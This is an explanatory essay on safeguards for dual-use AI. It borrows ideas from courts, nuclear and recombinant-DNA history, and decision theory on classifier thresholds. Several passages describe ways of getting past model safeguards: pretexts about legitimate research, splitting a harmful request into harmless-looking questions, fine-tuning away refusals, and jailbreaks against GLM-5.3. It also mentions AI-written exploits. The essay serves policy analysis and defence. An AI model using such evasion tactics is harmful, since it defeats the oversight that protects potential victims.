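# Safeguards for dual-use AI and what courts and other powerful institutions teach about them

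## Dual-use AI and the safeguards that courts place on power

A technology is dual-use when it has both legitimate and harmful uses, and nobody can easily separate them by looking only at the tool or at a request for it. The term has long been used in export control. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* summarises the European Union's legal definition, which covers goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. That definition is too narrow for AI, since the harmful user may be a thief, a stalker or a police force. But a definition that covered everything that could hurt someone would be useless, because it would include kitchen knives.

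*Blind Refusal* (2026), a paper about language models that refuse to help people get round unjust rules, offers a workable test, which is whether someone could take the dangerous knowledge from a helpful answer and use it to do serious harm in an unrelated situation. For example, a tenant whose landlord has unlawfully changed the locks may have every right to get back in, but instructions for defeating the lock would also work on other people's doors. Helping the tenant write an angry letter to the landlord doesn't raise this problem.

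General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, contrast them with systems that specialise in one function, and explain that general-purpose models learn from very large amounts of data instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote by hand. This matters for safeguards because a programmer can remove a dangerous function from ordinary software by deleting the code for it, but a general-purpose model has no such code to delete. The skills it uses to write a payroll program also let it write malicious code, and it sometimes develops abilities that its developer did not predict.

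### Software flaws and molecules

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Defenders and attackers do the same work to find vulnerabilities, but defenders then repair ("patch") them, while attackers use them to break in.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, saw skill at patching software and skill at exploiting it grow together in a model named Mythos Preview. It had the model and two predecessors attack software through roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the results on a five-step scale, with full control over the program at the top. The predecessors, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused one crash at the third step. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten targets, all of them fully patched. Anthropic had not trained it to do this. The ability came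 with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

Even a security warning is dual-use, because a software maker that discloses a flaw to protect its customers also tells attackers where to look. Customers are safe only if they install the fix before somebody writes an exploit. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can write one in hours instead of weeks, according to research the company shared with Axios (*Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026). The British minister for AI, Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Doubling every five months is about a fivefold increase in a year, so safeguards designed for today's models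 will soon be out of date.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from dual-use AI is an open question. Bengio and colleagues think the answer depends partly on choices about who gets access. They also note that defenders are at a disadvantage because anyone protecting a critical service needs a tool that has been proven reliable, while an attacker can use one that often fails.

Biology is the other standard example. Researchers use AI to design molecules and proteins for new medicines, and part of that work is predicting which candidates would be poisonous so they can discard them. Bengio and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which trivial changes turned a tool for reducing the toxicity of molecules into one for increasing it. This is not very surprising, because a program that can recognise poisons can be used to select them as well as to avoid them.

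Turning a design into a weapon is still difficult, because many AI-generated designs fail in the laboratory and an attacker also needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Some experts believe that these barriers still stop most novices. The evidence for this was mixed in late 2025, and models have improved considerably since. General-purpose models can also now operate the specialist design tools through an ordinary chat window. Most of those tools are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the files and run them outside the developer's control. A survey of 375 of the tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

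### Why the words of a request are not enough

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" Antibodies are the proteins with which the immune system recognises an invader. A vaccine designer needs to know which parts of a virus they bind to, and so does someone who wants to alter those parts to help the virus evade them. Because both could ask the question in exactly the same words, a system that sees only the question has to answer both of them or refuse both.

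Wybitul accepts that some requests are clearly harmless and others clearly harmful, and places the difficulty in a grey zone between them, where the harm depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Asking users to explain themselves is an unreliable safeguard because they can lie convincingly. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past models' filters by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. An attacker can also split a harmful request into questions that look harmless. A model that would refuse to explain how to hide a virus from the immune system may well answer a series of routine questions about proteins that together provide the same information.

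The missing facts lie outside the text: who the person is, what they have done before and what they mean to do next. An AI company can find out some of them, but doing so is something like an investigation, and people can abuse the power to investigate.

### Three possible abusers

AI companies design their safeguards mostly to prevent misuse by users, and with reason. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in a break-in, with humans making only the critical decisions. The head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, methods of attack and biological weapons, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons.

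The AI company is the second possible abuser. It decides what its model will refuse and to whom, can scan what people type, and knows more than any outsider about its product's faults. It could spy on users, cut off a critic or hide a bad test result. It can also shift blame to others. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often weaker and less able to prevent harm.

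The state can also use AI itself or pressure the companies that run it. The same committee heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

State and company can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Sonia Katyal (2022) describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. Her support from Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. A court ruled for her because nobody could tell her which factors the algorithm used.

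A safeguard against one of the three may also help another. Checking users' identities hinders criminals, but Wybitul concedes that it also creates a risk of surveillance, because it ties real names to requests. Many police forces, for example, would be interested in a list of everyone who has asked about viruses.

### Why courts are a useful comparison

A justice system can search a person's home, take their money and lock them up. No large society has managed without one, because somebody has to decide who did what and enforce the decision. But rulers have also used courts to persecute people. In 1637 the Star Chamber, an English royal court, had three men's ears cut off for pamphlets against the bishops. In Moscow between 1936 and 1938, Stalin's prosecutors tried old Bolshevik leaders for conspiracies that the secret police had invented, and the defendants confessed.

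England's Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 but kept the ordinary courts. Societies have mostly taken that course, keeping the power and attaching rules to it. Katyal describes the result as a kind of self-regulation that law developed against human fallibility, in which separate institutions check one another and independent judges review what the rest of government does. She thinks AI needs similar elements. Her model is the constitutional theorist John Hart Ely, who wanted judges to step in when those in power block the ways others could replace them, or when a majority keeps disadvantaging a minority out of prejudice. People judged by an AI system are often in a similar position. They had no say in its design, and a private company can often escape constitutional duties that bind a government.

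Critics of Ely object that he cared too much about process and too little about rights, and Katyal thinks they have a point. The objection also applies to AI safeguards, since even a fair procedure can enforce a bad rule, and some uses of AI may call for a ban. Courts are also slow and decide one case at a time, while an AI service answers millions of people a day, so the comparison needs testing before anyone relies on it.

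### What each safeguard is for

A procedural safeguard limits how someone may use a power, while a ban takes the power away. The safeguard sets who decides, on what evidence and with what review. To illustrate the main safeguards, suppose a detective suspects a chemistry teacher of making explosives at home.

*Separation of powers* means that different bodies make the law, enforce it and judge cases under it. It is meant to stop one faction from inventing an offence to target someone, then arresting and convicting them. *Prior authorisation* is permission, such as a search warrant, that a detective must get from someone independent, usually a judge, before using a power. It guards against searches made out of spite or curiosity, or in the hope that something will turn up. Review afterwards would come too late because a search cannot be undone.

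The *standard of proof* sets how certain a judge must be to make a decision, and it rises with what the person stands to lose. Reasonable grounds may be enough for a search, while a prison sentence needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard is meant to prevent punishment on a hunch. *Rules of evidence* govern what may count towards that certainty and how the other side may test it. They exclude confessions obtained by beating, and they let the teacher's lawyer question the technician who says the powder was explosive. Without these rules, an official could meet any standard of proof with worthless or invented material.

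*Notice* means telling the teacher what the authorities have decided or alleged, and why. An *appeal* lets her take the decision to a different body that can overturn it. Together they guard against secret decisions and against mistakes that nobody has a reason to correct. Due process requires that a person learn of a decision against them, receive reasons and get a hearing from someone impartial. The woman in West Virginia won because she had not received the reasons.

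Appeals, however, begin only when somebody complains, and a person who never learns of a search cannot complain about it. *Independent review* can cover such cases. An outside inspector with access to the files looks at how an institution uses its powers across many cases, and may find a pattern that no single case would reveal, such as searches that fall mostly on one neighbourhood. Finally, *penalties for officials* keep the other rules from being optional. A detective who lies to get a warrant may lose the job, pay damages or go to prison.

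### Trust and trustworthiness

The Moscow trials had judges, charges and a public gallery, and they convinced some observers even though the court did not deserve their trust. Joseph Davies, the American ambassador, attended the 1938 trial and reported to Washington that the evidence had proved treason.

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is something others give or withhold, while trustworthiness belongs to the person or institution they are judging and consists of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Pollsters can measure trust quite easily, but trustworthiness is much harder to measure because the untrustworthy have to disguise themselves.

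O'Neill thinks systems for holding people to account should give professionals and institutions a reason to behave well, and give everyone else evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system can do the first and fail at the second. For example, hospitals give patients long consent forms that few can follow, and a trustworthy doctor may lose a patient's trust as a result. School league tables are easy to read, but they assume that exam marks in all subjects are equivalent. O'Neill adds that, according to polls, public trust generally fell during the decades when accountability grew. That is only a correlation, and she was astonished at how little anyone had studied it.

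Both failures could occur in AI. A company could publish an appeals form but never read the submissions, which would make users feel safer without protecting them. Or it could run an excellent classifier (a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous) but keep its workings secret so that attackers cannot study them, which would leave outsiders with little evidence for judging it.

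Politicians tend to start from the need for trust. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, for example, warns that AI will not spread through the British economy unless people trust it, and wants to maximise that trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls the aim of having more trust misconceived. They disagree less than this suggests, because most of the gaps the committee wants to fill, such as the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, affect whether the companies deserve trust.

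### The questions in order

Someone who has to design or judge safeguards for dual-use AI can take the work in this order:

1. Does the older institution face a problem enough like this one for its methods to carry over?
2. How sure must a system be that a request is dangerous before it blocks the request?
3. Who may use the most dangerous capabilities, and how does the company check who they are?
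4. Whose permission does a company or a government need before it searches people's conversations?
5. When should an AI company report a user to the police?
6. What do blocked users learn about the decision, and who hears their appeal?
7. What evidence would show that a tool works and is safe?
8. Who inspects the AI companies, and what does a breach cost them?
9. What limits the government, both in its own use of AI and in its power over the companies?

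## Testing whether a comparison with another institution holds

A safeguard works in its original setting because certain facts hold there, and anyone who wants to borrow it for AI needs to know whether those facts hold for AI too. Counting the similarities between courts and AI companies doesn't answer this, because people can always find enough similarities to defend the comparison or enough differences to reject it.

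People who design aid programmes have the same problem. *External validity and policy adaptation* (Williams, 2017) describes a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave mothers extra food and advice on feeding. It worked well, but an exact copy in Bangladesh, mostly paid for by the World Bank in the 1990s, had little effect. The food arrived, and the mothers learned from the advice. But in rural Bangladesh men usually did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so most of the extra food went to other members of the family. In rural Tamil Nadu the mothers made these decisions themselves.

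The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie think we should look for "support factors" rather than similarity. These are the things a policy needs around it in order to work, as a World Bank blog post about their book explains. For example, an experiment in Tennessee found that children in smaller classes read better, but smaller classes didn't work in California, which lacked the spare rooms and enough qualified teachers that the Tennessee schools had. According to *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), a success elsewhere is evidence for success here only if the policy can play the same causal role in both places and a complete set of support factors is present here.

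### Four steps for borrowing a safeguard

The same reasoning gives a procedure for safeguards:

1. Name the abuse that the safeguard stops, and work out how it stops it.
2. List the conditions that must hold for it to work.
3. Check each condition for AI, using evidence where there is any.
4. Adopt the safeguard if the conditions hold, adapt it if some change would make up for a missing condition, and otherwise drop it.

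Naming the abuse first keeps people from copying only the visible parts of an institution. For example, one abuse that courts prevent is a decision by somebody with a stake in the result. A company could appoint a panel of distinguished people and call it a court, but the panel would do little to prevent that abuse if the company paid its members and could dismiss them.

An adapted safeguard has to go through the steps again because the changes depend on new conditions. Williams suggests that fieldworkers in Bangladesh could have visited homes to advise husbands and mothers-in-law as well. That would have required more money, different staff and families who trusted their advice.

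Williams presents his method as a way to structure judgement and doesn't think it can prove that a policy will work. The method's weakest point is probably the list of conditions, since people easily overlook a condition that has always held in their own setting. Cartwright and Hardie suggest imagining that the policy has already failed and then working out why.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

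Nuclear technology is one of the most common comparisons for AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use it. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked the reference lists of those she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without going into a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI.

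She sorted the 43 works into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a powerful technology, before anyone has settled how to control it. Researchers in this area often study the Baruch Plan of 1946, a proposal for international control of atomic materials that the Soviet Union rejected. The second is strategy between rival states. One proposal adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, so that each power could threaten to sabotage its rivals' AI systems to deter them from seeking dominance through AI. The third is international institutions, especially an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The fourth is safety regulation inside one country. Some of these works would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear regulators do.

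Critics reply that AI is too different from nuclear technology because it has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that researchers often use the analogy in ways that don't depend on close similarity. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, and draw warnings from it. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for instance, suggests that rivals will reject an agreement that locks in one country's lead. Nuclear history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made equally bold ones. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

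She is right that these uses need less similarity, but because of her selection rules, we can't tell from the 43 works how often the comparison helps. Somebody who looked at nuclear history and found nothing useful for AI would probably not have written a paper that qualified. The uses also carry different risks. A researcher can easily refine a concept that fits badly, but a government that copies an inspection system needs the conditions that system depends on. Even a warning applies only if whatever caused the old failure is present again.

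### Nuclear secrecy

Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, examine two cases where scientists tried to control a dangerous technology themselves. In one, the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. Some refused. He then proposed that journals accept their papers but delay printing them until it was safe, so that the physicists would still get credit for their discoveries. This depended on voluntary cooperation. It also alerted the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov, who noticed that an American journal was printing fewer papers on fission, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed his government harder to act.

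During the war the American government made secrecy compulsory, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 extended it into peacetime. Categories of nuclear information were "born secret", meaning secret by default until officials reviewed and released them. Even so, the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949, with help from its spies.

Officials also used secrecy against their critics. The Federation of Atomic Scientists had lobbied for civilian control of nuclear technology. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and a House of Representatives committee smeared its members with selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies. When the scientists tried to defend themselves, officials often cited national security and refused to show the scientists' lawyers the relevant information.

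Aidinoff and Kaiser suggest that excessive secrecy may have sped up the arms race. That is hard to establish, because nobody knows how soon the Soviet Union would have built a bomb if the United States had published everything. Secrecy may have delayed it somewhat. The abuse of secrecy is much better documented, and the condition that made it possible also exists in AI. Companies and governments have good reasons to hide some details of dangerous models, and the people who decide what to hide may also benefit from hiding it.

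### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues called for a voluntary pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that harmful bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 a larger group, almost all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California and drafted safety rules. These became the main basis for federal guidelines in June 1976, which covered only research funded by the National Institutes of Health. People still cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern their own work.

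Aidinoff and Kaiser think this leaves out most of the story. On the evening officials announced the guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the experiments Harvard and MIT wanted to run in his city. A new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board then met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. Researchers explained their plans to non-specialists, and the board held debates on competing safety proposals. The researchers had good reason to cooperate, since the city might ban the work completely if the board couldn't agree on rules the council would accept.

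The board asked for more than the federal guidelines required, including a five-person biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. In February 1977, two years after Asilomar, the council unanimously passed an ordinance. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and Aidinoff and Kaiser give the negotiated rules some of the credit. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the rules at least didn't drive those companies out.

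The two authors draw three principles from these cases and a third, the polygraph, and also set out those principles in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The first is that self-policing by researchers is not enough, especially once a technology has left the laboratory. The second is that oversight has to include people from outside the research community. The third is that reviews have to recur, because both the technology and the ways people use it change. The authors want civic organisations with a record of defending people's rights to have real power in those reviews.

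The principles carry over to AI more easily than the Cambridge board does. The board could work because inspectors could visit the laboratories and the city could close them. Developers of the largest AI models also use a limited number of very large buildings. But the people most at risk from a laboratory leak lived nearby and could attend the meetings, whereas an AI model can harm people anywhere. A city that banned a model would not protect its residents from an attacker using it elsewhere.

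### The warrant as a worked example

Suppose that anyone who wanted an AI model to write an exploit first had to get permission from someone independent, as a detective must before searching a house. The abuse is of a similar kind. A person uses a power that has proper uses for a bad purpose of their own, and a later review can't undo the damage. (If the police wanted to read a suspect's conversations with the model, the comparison would be much closer, since that is itself a search.)

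| Condition | Police search | Model that a company hosts | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can identify the user of the power | Yes, a named officer applies | Partly: people open false accounts, but the company can check identities | No |
| Uses are few enough for a person to review | Yes | Not for single requests; yes if permission covers a user or a project | No |
| There is time to deliberate | Usually | Not in ordinary use; yes if users apply in advance | No, the user has no need to wait |
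| Someone can withhold the power | In law, though an officer can still break down a door | Yes, the company can refuse requests or close accounts | No |
| The person who decides is independent | Yes, a judge | Usually not, since the company decides | Nobody decides |

For a model that a company hosts, the main obstacle is the number of requests. A judge who spent ten minutes on each could deal with about fifty in a working day, and a popular AI service receives that many in well under a second. A programmer repairing a server also can't wait until tomorrow for an answer. A company therefore can't require permission for every request, but it could give permission once, for a particular user and kind of work, and then monitor how that person uses it.

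This would be closer to a firearms licence than to a search warrant, and it would lose the warrant's limit to a particular place and purpose. A licence holder can do many things that nobody considered when granting the licence. Someone would also have to check that applicants are who they claim to be, and the company should not be the only judge of who qualifies.

A hosted model does better than the police on one condition, because the company can prevent misuse by not running the request. The law can only respond after an officer without a warrant has broken down a door. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists a host's other powers, which are to monitor use, limit how fast people send requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. The host loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads.

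### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and its developer sets them through expensive training. Releasing them openly lets a hospital keep its data on its own machines, speakers of a neglected language adapt the model, and researchers examine it without asking the developer. But the developer can't recall the weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and may never find out who has them.

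Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removing them more work. Many people don't have to do this themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The platform took down one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. Taking a model down also doesn't affect the copies people already have.

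In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights, citing safety. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese developer had publicly done so before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. However, people who run the model on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring, so the refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that remains.

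GLM-5.3's safeguards don't seem to stop attackers for long. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result, but others have also found the model capable. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed models.

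Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts open-weight models roughly half a year behind closed ones, which is a fair estimate of how long restricting access to a closed model delays others from getting the same capability. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, selected defenders got a head start and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but the restriction could not keep the capability from others permanently.

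Whether this leads to disaster is a separate question. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden jump in danger, and he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. He largely stood by this after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, but admitted to being nervous. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. An attacker who knows of a browser flaw, for example, still has to get victims to visit a particular website. If Lambert is right, society can cope without the gate, though with some harm, but he doesn't offer a way to restore it.

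### Moving the safeguard elsewhere

One reply is that safeguards for open-weight models should apply before release. The decision to release meets the warrant's conditions well. A known company makes it perhaps a few times a year, without an emergency, and can withhold the weights until someone else agrees. A mistaken release can't be undone, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every step before release more important.

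A reviewer would need to know what the most malicious users could do with the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for tests in which evaluators fine-tune the model for harmful purposes. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment, a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous skills later as models protected by standard methods. Methods that try to remove knowledge from a trained model have done worse, and even the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Leaving material out probably works better for biology than for hacking, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

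The reviewer could also ask about marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and technologies. This is a sensible question about any single release, but many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

The bigger difficulty is that no reviewer has authority over every developer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Licences are a weak substitute. Meta's prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway. Release rules may still slow the spread of dangerous models, but a single capable developer outside the rules can undo much of their effect.

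Another reply is to control physical inputs. Hatz describes proposals to treat advanced chips somewhat as governments treat the uranium and plutonium for bombs, since chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and nuclear history has no direct parallel to the release of trained weights, which lets other people run a model on far less hardware than it took to train. In biology, governments can still control laboratory equipment and materials after the weights are released.

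An attack on software requires very little that could be controlled. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes into working attacks with about $1,000 of computing power, which anyone can rent without attracting attention. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

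The remaining option is punishment, which doesn't require access to the model. Breaking into someone's computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses. But the police have to find the attacker, who may live in a country that won't cooperate. Punishment also comes after the harm, which may be tolerable for theft, where a court can sometimes get the money back, but not for an epidemic. In a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) adds that rare intentions become a serious problem when very many people hold a dangerous capability. If ten million people have a model and one in a million of them wants to cause mass deaths, that is ten people, and some of them may not care whether they go to prison.

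The remaining option is to make the targets harder to attack, a kind of resilience that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also calls for. The attack on Firefox exploited the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and Mozilla can shorten that delay no matter who has the model.

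## Setting the threshold between wrongful blocking and missed misuse

A company that hosts its own model can check each request before the model answers. The check can wrongly treat a harmless request or person as dangerous (a false positive), as when a classifier blocks a nurse's question about overdoses, or it can let a dangerous request through (a false negative). A stricter check misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless people, so somebody has to decide how much suspicion justifies blocking.

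### The formula

Suppose the probability that a request is dangerous is p. Call the cost of a false positive F and the cost of a missed misuse M. Blocking does harm only if the request was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Allowing the request does harm only if it was dangerous, so its expected cost is p × M. Blocking is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

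p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for courts and links the 50% threshold to civil lawsuits, where a wrong decision does about the same damage whichever side it favors.

Criminal courts require more certainty. In 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Volokh's *n Guilty Men* explains that lawyers now call this ten-to-one ratio the Blackstone ratio. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, F is 10, M is 1, and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

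A company guarding against biological weapons would probably weigh the two errors the other way round, treating a missed misuse as worse than a wrongful block. If one missed misuse is as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks, the threshold is 1/10,001, so the company should block a request with only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous.

These numbers are less exact than they look. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) explains that the simple formula leaves out the value of correct decisions. Strictly, F should be the difference in value between leaving an innocent person alone and punishing them, and M the difference between catching a guilty person and missing them. One legal scholar scored a correct conviction at +1, a false acquittal at −1, a false conviction at −10 and a correct acquittal at 0. F is then 10 and M is 2, so the threshold drops to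 10/12, or 83%. Other proposals based on Blackstone's ratio put the threshold anywhere between 55% and 95%.

People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Jellema describes a survey about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when needed. The typical doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. The formula then gives a threshold above 99% for the patients and 12.5% for the doctors. At an AI company, the staff decide how bad each error is, and their position is something like the doctors', since the company would be blamed for an attack while a blocked student would merely be annoyed. This is a good reason to make companies state how bad they assume each error to be.

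### A million sessions

Because malicious users are rare, even a good classifier's flags are mostly wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000,000 sessions (separate conversations or tasks) with a model are malicious, and a classifier flags 95% of the malicious sessions and 4% of the harmless ones. It catches 19 malicious sessions but also flags about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 2,100 is correct.

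Using odds gives the same result more quickly. Before the check, the odds that a session is malicious are about 1 to 50,000. The classifier is about 24 times as likely to flag a malicious session as a harmless one (95% divided by 4%), so multiplying by 24 gives odds of about 1 to 2,100 that a flagged session is malicious. To reach Blackstone's ten to one with a single classifier that still caught 95% of malicious sessions, the company would need one that flagged no more than about two harmless sessions in a million.

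A 1 in 2,100 chance is still well above the threshold of 1 in 10,000. If a missed misuse does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the 19 correct flags prevent as much harm as 190,000 wrongful blocks would cause, and the company makes only 40,000 wrongful blocks to get them. So a classifier can still be worth having when more than 99.9% of its alarms are false.

If a second check on the flagged sessions catches 90% of the malicious ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 17 malicious sessions and 400 harmless ones remain, so about 1 flag in 24 is right. At ten minutes a session, a person could read these 417 sessions in about 70 hours, compared with more than 6,600 hours for everything the first classifier flagged.

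This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same place. If a man who merely looks like the defendant walks past one camera, he probably walks past the other too, so the second recording adds almost no evidence. Similarly, two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to wrongly flag the same virology homework. If the second check flagged half of the harmless sessions it saw instead of 1%, about 20,000 harmless sessions would still be flagged, and only about 1 flag in 1,200 would be right. A check on something other than the wording, such as the account's history, would probably be more independent.

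### A ladder of consequences

The threshold of 1 in 10,000 depended on F being small. F may be small if the only consequence is a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. The user can carry on working, and nobody accuses them of anything. If the company instead closed every account the same classifier flagged, it would remove about 40,000 harmless customers along with 19 malicious ones.

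Jellema's example shows how the reversal goes wrong when the consequence is more severe. He imagines a law that lets the state detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years to prevent new crimes. He first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about 10%, and he finds this far too low. The assumption came from an article by John Monahan that compared a killing with three days in hospital. Two years of detention is much worse than three days in hospital, and most violence is less serious than murder, so Jellema treats the errors as nearly equal, which raises the threshold to about 50%.

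Epps, in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), argues that Blackstone's ratio became prominent largely because death was the only penalty for many crimes in Blackstone's time and earlier. He sees no compelling justification for it today. Even if he is wrong about prison sentences, there is little reason to apply a ratio shaped by the death penalty when the harm from a wrongful block is a slightly worse answer from a chatbot.

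A company needs a different threshold for each consequence. The table below counts a wrongful fallback as 1 unit of harm and a missed misuse as 10,000. The other values are invented, and people will disagree about them, but the order is hard to dispute.

| Consequence | Cost to a harmless person | Act if the probability is above | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | 1 | 0.01% | One flag (0.05%) is enough |
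| Outright refusal | 10 | 0.1% | Needs both checks (4%) |
| Suspension until a person has reviewed the case | 300 | 3% | Needs both checks |
| Permanent ban | 1,000 | 9% | Not enough |
| Arrest | 5,000 | 33% | Not enough |
| Long prison sentence | 100,000 | 91% | Not enough |

M should include only the harm that a step prevents beyond what lighter steps already prevent. Without that limit, the millions of deaths an engineered epidemic could cause might make M high enough for the formula to support arresting people on very thin evidence. If the fallback has denied an attacker the dangerous answer, arresting everyone the classifier flagged prevents only what the attacker might do by other means. The police would also have to investigate 40,000 innocent people, which would leave them less time for the 19.

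Some philosophers would reject the calculation entirely for punishment. In a well-known puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and no evidence shows which one did not take part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, which is above any usual threshold, yet most people think a court should not convict him on that alone. Others reply that this intuition is a bias, because eyewitness evidence is often less reliable than the statistics.

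A fallback mostly avoids this dispute because it doesn't claim that the user did anything wrong. It is closer to a refused licence than to a punishment. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) separates rules that control future conduct, such as licensing, from rules that punish past acts. Kaplow thinks the right amount of evidence for rules about future conduct depends on the harms and benefits, as it does in medicine, where no sensible doctor would adopt a general rule that it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy one. In his view, that amount may be far lower or much higher than courts usually require.

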